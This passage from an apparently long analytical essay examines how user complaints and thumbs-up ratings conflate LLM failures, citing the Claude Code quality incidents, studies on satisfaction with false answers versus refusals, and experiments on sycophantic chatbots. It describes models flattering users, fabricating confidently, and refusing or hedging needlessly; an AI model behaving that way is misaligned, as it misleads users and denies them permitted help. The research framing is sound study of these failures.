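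It is also unclear how many users were reacting to any of this. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, thought it more likely that people were noticing flaws as the novelty wore off. If he was right, users would have been almost as likely to say "GPT-4 has got worse" about a model that hadn't changed. The tests show that GPT-4's behaviour changed on particular tasks, but not that users were complaining about those tasks. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can harm users as much as a loss of capability, because prompts that used to work stop working. Users may therefore have had a real problem even if they mistook a change in behaviour for a loss of capability.

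The complaints about GPT-5's tone are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Users called it cold and robotic. OpenAI took this to mean that the model "felt too formal" and announced a warmer, friendlier version, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. But "cold" could also refer to short answers, a change in the model's caution in either direction, or the loss of a familiar companion. It could also mean that the model flattered people less, in which case a warmer tone might bring back the flattery OpenAI had been trying to remove.

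Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested whether GPT-4o's successors had lost empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had a language model score the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. The average empathy scores were 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. The score for recognizing a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. They conclude that users had noticed a change in how the models balanced caution against engagement and had called it a loss of empathy.

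I think this is too strong a conclusion for the evidence.

Every model had instructions to "be warm", which may have removed the difference users noticed. The test also left out the full GPT-5 model and used no human raters. Michael Keeman's company makes the scoring tool. Still, the test does show that "empathy" can cover several qualities, some of which can rise while others fall.

### Right about the behaviour, wrong about the cause

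*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) linked complaints about GPT-5 to its router, the component that chooses which model answers each query. The router broke for part of the launch period, and OpenAI admitted that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, in an announcement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Users who reported poor answers at the time were right that the answers were poor, but retraining GPT-5 to give better ones would not have repaired the router.

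Anthropic had a more complicated case in the same month. Developers shared examples of Claude writing worse code, and some speculated that the company was throttling the model or had quietly changed it, as The Decoder reported. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces the trouble to three infrastructure bugs:

- A routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations.
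- A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code.
- A compiler fault sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration.

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic then raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user could get a run of bad answers while another got none. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the bugs "created a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

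Some reports were much more useful than others for finding the bugs. A Thai character is very unlikely to appear in an English answer unless something has gone wrong in how the system picks words, so a screenshot of one narrows the search. The complaint "Claude has got worse" is about as likely under any of the three bugs, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Anthropic thanked users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults.

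The same thing happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On 14 April, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that users complained it ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work. Many suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. On 23 April, Anthropic attributed the problems to three unrelated changes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

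| Change | Dates in 2026 | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Older reasoning deleted after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper return to old sessions | A bug repeated the deletion every turn, which caused forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
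| Word limit on messages | 16 to 20 April | Less verbosity | Worse code |

The first change was itself a response to users' complaints that the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Internal tests suggested that medium effort would make the model only slightly less intelligent, but users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the higher setting.

The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour away. Because of the bug, Claude kept losing its record of why it had chosen its approach as it worked. The deletions also forced the system to reprocess more text, which Anthropic believes explains seemingly unrelated complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

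The word limit was a line in the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before a user's conversation. It told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic wanted to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less verbose, and several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, its engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

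Each change reached different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Two unrelated internal experiments then hid the deletion bug from Anthropic's engineers, who took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The company says it was able to diagnose the problems because people used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

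Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, made an unusually thorough complaint. She analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Claude had gone from reading files before it changed them to editing first, and she connected this to a fall in the depth of its reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that a February update had only hidden the reasoning from view, and that this had probably misled her analysis. But Anthropic had also lowered the default effort in March, so she may have been partly right about the cause as well as right about the behaviour. The shift she measured began in late February, before any of the three changes, which suggests that Anthropic's account may not cover everything she saw.

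The rationing theory is also difficult to settle from outside the company, because users can see that Claude thinks less but not why Anthropic made that choice. Anthropic says it never deliberately degrades its models, but lower effort uses less computing power per task, whatever the reason for choosing it.

### Failures that draw no complaint

All of these complaints began with someone noticing a problem, but in an automated pipeline, where one program passes Claude's output to the next, there may be nobody to notice. InfoQ quotes a developer who said that drops in quality there stay "silent until 3 tasks downstream". By then the user may complain about the later task, or about a different tool.

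Inexperienced users can miss a failure that is in front of them. During the Claude Code episode, Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, warned that novice developers wouldn't catch the flaws and would put serious defects into working software (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). If he was right, most of the complaints came from people skilled enough to see the problem, and few came from the novices, who were most exposed to it.

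Users may even be fond of a model that fails them. In one of Keeman and Keeman's scripted conversations, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 out of 10 in the early turns, whereas GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. This was only one scenario, run five times per model. Still, a person in acute distress is poorly placed to judge whether the chatbot has recognised the danger, and may remember only that it was kind. Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, so a developer who relied on public feedback would have had little reason to look for this fault.

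### Users as detectors and engineers as diagnosticians

One could object that it matters little if complaints merge different failures, because users need only detect trouble and engineers can diagnose it. A user can report a bad answer without knowing what went wrong, just as a patient can report a pain without knowing which organ is causing it.

OpenAI's experience with its coding agent, Codex, supports the objection. In autumn 2025 users complained that Codex had deteriorated, although neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team rebuilt its feedback command. The new menu was coarse, offering only "bug", "good result", "bad result" and "other", plus a text box. But each report now let engineers trace the conversation through the company's systems, down to the hardware that had run it. They were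 soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

The team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex lost accuracy when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in how the system chose words made the model switch languages mid-answer. Users had also said that tasks were taking longer, although measured delays had improved. Sample conversations showed the model retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, which the team considered inefficient. Users had noticed a problem that wasn't visible in the metrics, and they didn't need to know its cause to do so. In April 2025, users went further by publicly identifying a specific fault, GPT-4o's flattery, that OpenAI's metrics had not identified.

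The division of labour worked for Codex because the engineers had the conversations, ways to test each suspicion and a team dedicated to the work. Anthropic lacked some of this in 2025. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback, according to a company statement quoted by Willison. Its evaluations also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When a complaint arrives without the conversation, engineers may have only the user's description of what happened, so its wording matters again.

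Tests can also be too insensitive to confirm what users report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies of how models' behaviour changes over time and finds that none states how small a change it could detect. If an evaluation finds no difference, the users may be imagining the decline, or the evaluation may not be sensitive enough to detect it. Anthropic's first tests of the word limit missed the 3% drop that the broader set revealed.

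Technical faults are also easier to diagnose than verbosity or flattery. An engineer can establish that a server received the wrong requests without asking any user what they wanted. But even a complete technical record of a conversation may not be enough to tell whether a response was verbose or flattering.

The objection fails most clearly when complaints go into training without an engineer checking them first. Anthropic eventually traced the spring 2026 complaints to product settings and a bug, and the model's weights had not changed. If the company had instead fed each thumbs-down directly into a reward model, training would have penalised answers that Claude gave after losing its own reasoning. The weights would have shifted to compensate for a fault outside them, and the shift would have remained after someone fixed the bug.

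## What users report, what they miss and what they reward

Complaints show developers only the failures that users noticed and reported. The detection rate is the share of cases that users notice, and the complaint rate is the share of noticed cases that they report. Both rates can vary by type of failure. If few people complain about flattery, models may seldom flatter, users may not notice the flattery, or users may notice it and not mind. Experiments can help tell these possibilities apart because the researchers know which answers are bad before anyone rates them.

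### Answers to an open question

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, collected 388 survey responses from users of seven chatbots in late 2025. An open-ended question asked for the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models. They sorted the 170 replies into themes, of which these ten were the most common.

| Theme | Replies | Share | Closest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 38 | 22.4% | Fabrication |
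| Censorship | 26 | 15.3% | Evasion |
| Lost context | 17 | 10.0% | None |
| Usage limits | 15 | 8.8% | None |
| Slow responses | 14 | 8.2% | None |
| Ignored instructions | 13 | 7.6% | None |
| Verbosity | 13 | 7.6% | Verbosity |
| Repetition | 10 | 5.9% | None |
| Poor reasoning | 8 | 4.7% | None |
| Sycophancy | 5 | 2.9% | Flattery |

Fabrication, flattery, evasion and verbosity account for 82 of the 170 replies, or 48%. The count is approximate because some poor reasoning consists of false statements and some repetition is padding. Still, nobody gave the respondents these categories, so at least some users can say without help that a model invented something, refused a request or went on too long.

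The ranking is less reliable than its decimal places make it look. Awan and colleagues sorted the replies themselves and didn't measure whether other people would sort them the same way. They describe the counts as rough indicators of what stood out to people. Since users call many kinds of error "hallucination", the largest theme may include replies that belong elsewhere. The sample is also unusual. They recruited mainly through professional networks and Reddit communities about AI, and about 80% of the respondents who described their habits used a chatbot daily. Such people are probably better than most at spotting an invented citation and more likely to know the word "sycophancy".

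The wording of the question also matters, because a respondent who disliked flattery but disliked invented citations more would probably have mentioned only the citations. The 2.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people had noticed flattery, and it does not measure how often they received it.

Many users who notice a failure don't complain. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates and described how students diagnose and recover from the model's failures, for example by rephrasing the question, supplying more context or starting again. A student who rephrases a question has noticed that something went wrong, but the log contains no complaint, and the new wording may not reveal what the problem was.

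### Censorship and hallucination are not opposites

Awan and colleagues call hallucination and censorship, the two most common frustrations, "a direct engineering tradeoff". They argue that hallucination comes from too little constraint and censorship from too much, so stricter filters would reduce hallucination but increase censorship.

This merges refusing a request on policy grounds with abstaining when the model doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model invents a citation for a student and refuses to write a murder scene for a novelist. Loosening the rule on violent content would let the novelist have her scene without making the model invent more citations, because that rule doesn't check whether citations exist. Teaching the model to say "I don't know" when it can't recall a source would help the student, but the model would still refuse to write the scene. The survey's censorship theme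 covers excessive refusals and blocked creative work, which are mostly matters of policy.

The trade-off may exist as a side effect of training. Experiments on models' internal activity suggest that policy refusal and abstention share some mechanisms, so training against one may weaken the other. But the survey provides no evidence of this, because it didn't measure how often any model fabricated or refused. ChatGPT featured prominently in both kinds of complaint, which doesn't fit a simple trade-off between them, although it was also the most widely used product in the sample. A developer who assumed the trade-off was real might tolerate needless policy refusals for the sake of accuracy without making the model any more accurate.

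Models do face a trade-off between fabrication and abstention. A model that isn't sure can guess or decline, and users may not reward the choice a careful developer would want.

### False answers against no answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, measured how 599 adults in the United States reacted to true answers, false answers and refusals. They took 36 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write both a true and a false answer to each. Each participant saw 18 of the questions, with one response per question, and rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. They also rated the accuracy of every response except refusals on a similar scale.

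The participants were in five groups. One group saw nine true answers, nine false ones and no refusals. Two groups saw two refusals, and the other two saw four, with the remaining responses split evenly between true and false. The refusals read "I'm unable to answer that question". In two of the four groups that saw refusals, they also gave a reason, either that the AI hadn't found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

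| Group | Satisfaction, true | Satisfaction, false | Satisfaction, refusal | Accuracy, true | Accuracy, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four refusals, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

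In every group, people rated the false answers 0.75 to 0.92 points less accurate than the true ones. But wherever there were refusals, people were much more satisfied with the false answers than with the refusals.

A developer who had only the satisfaction scores would learn the second fact and not the first. The scores would suggest that guessing is always better than declining. If the model has probability p of being right, the figures for the group with two unexplained refusals give a guess an average satisfaction of

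3.75p + 2.98(1 − p)

which is at least 2.98 even when p is zero. A refusal earns 1.23. On the accuracy tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised, a model that is certain to be wrong gains nothing by guessing. Here it gains 1.75 points.

The scores could also lead the developer to choose the less accurate system. Satisfaction across all 18 responses averaged 3.38 in the group that saw no refusals and 3.21 in the group that saw two explained refusals. The first group received nine false answers and the second eight. The difference in satisfaction only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), so it might not replicate.

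The scores would also hide that refusing didn't lower people's opinion of the system as a whole. When participants rated the whole system at the end on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, the ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. A thumbs-down button attached to each answer would therefore record a heavy penalty for refusing, little or none of which would show up in a questionnaire at the end of the session.

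### Did people knowingly prefer the false answers?

Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction may depend partly on how much people value a definite answer, even one they doubt. They imagine a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. The user prefers the wrong answer, "State College", to an admission of uncertainty, despite realising that the answer could be wrong.

The averages also fit a simpler explanation, that people like the answers they believe. The false answers scored about 3.1 for accuracy, near the middle of the scale, which could mean that everyone was unsure or that about half the ratings came from people who were fooled. Suppose people either fully believe an answer and rate its accuracy 5, or fully disbelieve it and rate it 1. The group with two unexplained refusals would then have believed about 52% of the false answers and 72% of the true ones. Suppose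 they also rate their satisfaction 4.7 for answers they believe and 1.23 for answers they disbelieve, the same as for a refusal. Their average satisfaction would be 3.02 for false answers and 3.71 for true ones, close to the actual averages of 2.98 and 3.75.

None of these imaginary people prefers an answer they disbelieve to a refusal, yet their averages almost match those of the real participants. Real opinions are less clear-cut, and some participants probably preferred a doubtful answer to none. But when asked in general whether they would rather get some answer from an AI system than no answer, participants averaged 3.03, which suggests no strong preference either way.

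The two explanations call for different remedies. If people reward false answers because they believe them, showing sources or adding a fact-check before the rating should make the ratings more accurate. If they reward answers they know to be doubtful, better information won't be enough, and the developer needs to ask about accuracy separately. Nahar and colleagues have published the individual ratings, so researchers could check how satisfied people were with the answers they rated as inaccurate.

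### What a low score for a refusal means

The refusals scored very low, but the experiment can't show whether people would rate a justified "I don't know" higher than an evasion. "I'm unable to answer that question" could equally be a policy refusal, and participants couldn't tell whether the system really lacked the answer.

Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare. With four refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. So a refusal's rating depends partly on how many others the user has seen, and a developer looking at one conversation turn wouldn't know that number.

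When a system sometimes declined to answer, people also rated the answers it did give as no more accurate than those of a system that never declined. They might have taken its refusals as a sign that it was surer of the answers it gave, but their ratings didn't reflect this.

Some users were less able to separate the failures than others. Nahar and colleagues measured participants' need for cognitive closure, which is how much they want definite answers and dislike ambiguity. People who scored low (one standard deviation below the mean) rated true answers 0.93 points more accurate than false ones, while the gap for people who scored high was 0.72. The high scorers also rated the never-refusing system 0.41 points higher overall. If they are also the users most likely to press thumbs-down on a refusal, their feedback would be the least informative about accuracy and would penalize refusals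 the most, but the experiment didn't test who uses such buttons.

The setting was artificial because participants hadn't chosen the questions, couldn't follow up and had nothing to lose by believing a false answer. Someone who needs to know whether two medicines are safe together might be much more grateful for an honest refusal, and might also be more frustrated by it.

### Confidence and length

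Users who can't check an answer often judge it by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The models are old, but the experiment is mainly about the people reading their answers. Participants saw a question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

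Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, they gave the correct one a higher probability of being right about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities ranked the correct answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, so these probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

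Steyvers and colleagues then varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. The shortest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", in about nine words. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words and long ones 64 to 115, depending on the model. Participants thought an answer more likely to be correct when it came with a short explanation than with the bare phrase, and more likely still with a long one. The extra text didn't improve their judgment. They ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare phrase, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

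So a user who complains about six paragraphs may also find them convincing. For the tenant with the broken boiler, a history of tenancy law could make the invented section of the housing act more believable, and the verbosity would then help to hide the fabrication. But the experiment measured belief, not enjoyment, so it doesn't show that people would have given the long explanations a thumbs-up. Some participants may have believed them and been bored.

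Confident wording also had a strong effect. Participants thought answers introduced with "I am sure" were the most likely to be correct, and those introduced with "I am not sure" the least likely. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate. But a developer who relied on satisfaction might remove honest expressions of doubt, since Nahar and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with responses they perceived as confident.

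*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a newer experiment in which people made decisions with an AI system's advice and rated their confidence in those decisions from 1 to 7. Their confidence was again higher when the AI was more certain, averaging about 5.9 when its certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the advice was right made a smaller difference (5.8 against 5.7). But people who received an explanation were no more confident than people who received none. They were rating their own decisions and not the AI's answer, which may be why this result differs from that of Steyvers and colleagues. The result is still a reason not to assume that more text always increases trust.

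Even help with checking doesn't reliably correct overconfidence. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) describes an early experiment in which people judged whether claims were true using search results, AI explanations or both. When they got a claim wrong, their confidence still averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a user in that position would have no reason to complain.

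### Flattery

Only five replies in the survey were about flattery, but it may still be common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. On average, the models' answers contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases. The verdict is only a majority opinion, so not every disagreement is flattery. Still, a failure that may be this common should produce more complaints if people noticed it and minded.

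Cheng and colleagues then tested how people rate such answers. In the first experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves as the author of one of four posts and read a reply that either took the author's side or agreed with the forum. Those who read the flattering reply rated its quality 9% higher, trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves about 2 points more in the right on a 7-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

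In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds, and the preference for the flattering version was about as large. This result is harder to interpret because the chatbot in the other condition was told to treat the person's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would like being treated that way, and since the conflicts were ambiguous, the condemnation may have been no more deserved than the approval. People might have rated a chatbot that weighed both sides as highly as the flattering one. The first experiment is better evidence that people reward undeserved agreement. It is less affected by this problem because its critical replies followed the forum's verdict.

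The participants described the flattering model as objective, fair or free from bias about as often as they did the critical one. They weren't simply choosing comfort over honesty, because they took the flattery for an independent assessment that happened to favour them.

People may also fail to notice flattery when it harms their work. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 novices to fix faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, using each on different programs. One chatbot endorsed the novices' mistaken ideas and the other corrected them, but both behaved similarly when the novice had made no mistake. The novices performed significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot and spent more time following unhelpful advice.

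In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 24 said they noticed no difference between the chatbots. Five noticed other differences, such as formatting, tone or depth of explanation. Only seven described anything like agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. On average, the novices rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

Some did notice that they had got worse results, but blamed themselves and so had no complaint to make about the chatbot. One thought their questions had been uninformed, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because the questions weren't open-ended enough. Fabrication seems to provoke less self-blame. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) collected 152 comments from students about their experiences of hallucination, and only 4% attributed the problem to the prompt. Those students had been asked about a failure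 they already recognised, though, so the two studies aren't strictly comparable.

Half of the novices had noticed chatbots being too agreeable outside the experiment. They described a chatbot that gave inconsistent answers because it kept agreeing with them. A user who changes her mind mid-conversation may notice this by accident. The novices mostly had no such clue during the experiment, because they never saw both chatbots respond to the same mistaken idea.

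Bo and colleagues also found disagreement about friendly language. Some novices felt it encouraged them to ask questions, while others took an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning that the answer might contain hallucinations. If one of the wary users presses thumbs-down and chooses "inaccurate", the feedback is recorded as a complaint about fabrication even though the tone prompted it.

### Ratings from real conversations

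Laboratory participants rate what researchers show them, so their ratings are worth comparing with ordinary feedback. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used an automated classifier to look for conversations that might lead people to false beliefs, to moral judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. For example, a model might confirm a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, or write every message for the user to send in a romance.

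All three kinds of conversation had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues report that this held across subjects, so the difference isn't just due to people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

Ratings differed sharply according to whether users had realised that something was wrong. The share of thumbs-up ratings was still above average where the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on the model's suggestions against their own values. These users often expressed regret, for instance after sending a message the model had written and then feeling that "it wasn't me".

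These ratings are only partly evidence about flattery, because confirming a delusion is both flattery and fabrication, while ghostwriting a love letter is neither. Users also rated whole conversations, so they may have liked the rest of the chat but not the risky part. And nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, if users easily noticed such behaviour and disliked it, they would probably have rated these conversations lower, not higher.

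### Unable to tell, or never asked

The evidence differs a good deal between the failures, and within evasion and flattery it differs between the kinds.

| Failure | Do users notice it? | Do they report it? | How do they rate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Partly | Often, when asked openly | Below a true answer, far above a refusal |
| Flattery: agreement | Seldom, unless the model contradicts itself | Rarely | Above justified criticism |
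| Flattery: praise | Some notice the tone | Rarely, and sometimes as a suspected error | Some like it and some distrust it |
| Evasion: policy refusal | Yes, but not whether the rule applies | Often, as "censorship" | Very low, if users treat it like other refusals |
| Evasion: abstention | Yes, but not whether the model knew | Not separately counted | Very low, a little better with a reason |
| Verbosity | Some do | Sometimes | Unclear, though length can make an answer more believable |

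The studies here don't cover vague answers or needless questions. These are harder to spot than an outright refusal, so users may not punish them as severely. A vague answer may get some of the credit that false answers got, because it looks like an answer.

Some users could tell two failures apart but were never asked to, and a better question would fix that. It wouldn't help users who can't tell them apart.

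Users mostly fail to distinguish fabrication from refusal in their feedback because they have no opportunity to report the two separately. Nahar's participants, who rated both accuracy and satisfaction, marked false answers down for accuracy but still preferred them to refusals. If they had rated only satisfaction, they would have appeared to endorse the fabrications. Responses to the open survey question also support this explanation, as do interviews in which users separate the failures when given time to explain. However, people often don't know whether an answer is false. Participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues had every chance to express doubt, but they doubted wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones.

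Needless refusals combine the two problems. If asked, the tenant can say that she didn't get an answer, but only the developer can find out whether the refusal was justified.

Users come closer to being truly unable to notice flattery by agreement. Bo and colleagues asked the novices whether they had noticed any differences, and most still couldn't identify the one that mattered, so adding "too agreeable" to a list of complaints would probably have changed little. More specific questions revealed more. The novices rated the corrective chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and for how much they felt they had improved, although their ratings of helpfulness and reliability showed no clear difference. With only 24 people, this result is tentative, but it suggests that users can sometimes report a consequence of flattery without recognising the flattery.

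Most users should be able to tell you whether a response was too long, but their answer won't show whether the length also made them believe something false.

Timing limits what people can report about any of these failures. Most products ask for a rating as soon as the answer appears, when a user knows whether she liked it but often not whether it was right. The regretful users in the Claude data could rate the consequences because they returned to the same conversation after acting on the advice. If the tenant stops paying rent because of an invented section of the housing act, she may not discover the error until her landlord takes her to court. Her thumbs-up may already be in the training data by then.

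## Why correcting one failure can worsen another

Merging different complaints does harm only if the failures behind them need different remedies. If one change to a model reduced fabrication, flattery, evasion and verbosity together, a developer could make it without knowing which one the tenant disliked. If the remedies differ but don't interact, a developer who misreads her complaint wastes some effort and leaves the real fault in place. In the worst case, the remedies conflict, and fixing the failure the developer thinks she meant worsens the one she did mean.

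With the invented figures used earlier, an answer that got a thumbs-down and no comment had a 62% chance of being a fabrication and a 38% chance of being an evasion. A developer who responds by training the model to decline more often is probably making the right change, but it worsens the fault behind more than a third of these complaints.

### Declining and guessing

A model with low confidence in an answer can guess or decline. Its confidence is an imperfect guide to whether the answer is correct, so training it to decline when confidence is low removes some correct answers along with the wrong ones.

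Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning it is right on 70% of the questions where it is 70% sure.

| Model's confidence | Questions | Right if it answers | Wrong if it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 21 |

If a model answers all 100 questions, it gets 68 right and 32 wrong. If it declines whenever it is less than 50% sure, it avoids 21 wrong answers and loses 9 right ones. Raising the threshold to 90% avoids another 9 wrong answers but loses 21 more right ones. So the more cautious the model gets, the more right answers it loses for each fabrication it avoids, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

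The model would lose more right answers if training made it decline questions regardless of its confidence. Declining 30 questions this way would lose about 20 right answers to avoid about 10 wrong ones. Part of the trade-off is therefore inherent in the limits of what the model knows, and part comes from a remedy that ignores the model's confidence. Nahar and colleagues describe a method called R-Tuning, which trains a model to answer the questions it is confident about and decline the others.

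*HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for fabrication, shows how much two models can differ in how often they decline to answer and how often they fabricate. On one task with answerable factual questions, Llama-3.1-405B, a 2024 model from Meta, fabricated least when it answered (26.84% of the time) but declined 56.77% of the questions. GPT-4o declined only 4.13%, but 45.15% of its answers were wrong. Those percentages work out as follows for every 100 questions.

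| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 31.6 | 11.6 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 43.3 | 4.1 |

Which model did better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. GPT-4o scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about two-thirds of the credit for a right one, and Llama scores higher if it is more. Under the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues propose, the two models would tie at the penalty that goes with an instruction to answer only when more than about 40% confident.

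The comparison is limited because the models differ in knowledge as well as caution. Also, if Llama didn't know the answer to an answerable question, it was right to decline, even though *HalluLens* counts that as a false refusal. Llama gave more right answers as the questions got easier while its error rate stayed roughly level, which suggests that it was at least declining more of the hard ones.

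It's more informative to follow one model over the same questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) did this by giving models more time to reason before they answered short factual questions. In 93.1% of the cases where longer reasoning stopped Grok-3 mini from fabricating, the model declined to answer rather than finding the right answer. With more reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attempted questions it had previously declined, and these accounted for 95.0% of its new fabrications. In both models, most of the change in fabrication came from a change in how often the model declined to answer.

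Newer models still vary widely in how often they decline requests. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) checked code from five models for references to software packages that don't exist. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or returned no usable code 1.27% of the time, while GPT-5.4-mini, on its lowest reasoning setting, did so 31.51% of the time. The paper reports two fabrication rates: the share of all responses that contain an invented package, and the share of package names that are invented. Refusals affect only the first. Suppose a model invents a package in 10% of its programs and then starts refusing 30% of requests at random. The first rate falls from 10% to 7%, though the programs it still writes are no safer, and the second rate stays the same. A developer who tracked only the first rate would mistake more frequent refusals for progress on fabrication.

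*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 programming prompts and found that the larger problem was still models declining too rarely. Overall, the models fabricated answers to 94% of prompts involving nonexistent packages from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and even the largest models did so 87% of the time. Stronger models hedged more often. Some reasoning models used their whole output allowance deliberating and never answered, which avoids fabrication but doesn't help the user.

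Clarifying questions pose the same problem. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on questions that didn't specify what they referred to. The models asked for clarification about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, less accurately than usual but without expressing more doubt. If a developer responds to complaints about needless questions by penalising all questions, the model will probably guess more often which country the tenant lives in, and therefore which law applies.

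### Warmth and accuracy

When users called GPT-5 cold, OpenAI made it warmer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested what harm such a change can do. They took 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one with more empathy, informality and validation, while keeping its meaning and facts. They then trained 2024 versions of five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

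The warm models made more errors on all four tests of questions with checkable answers.

| Test | What it covers | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
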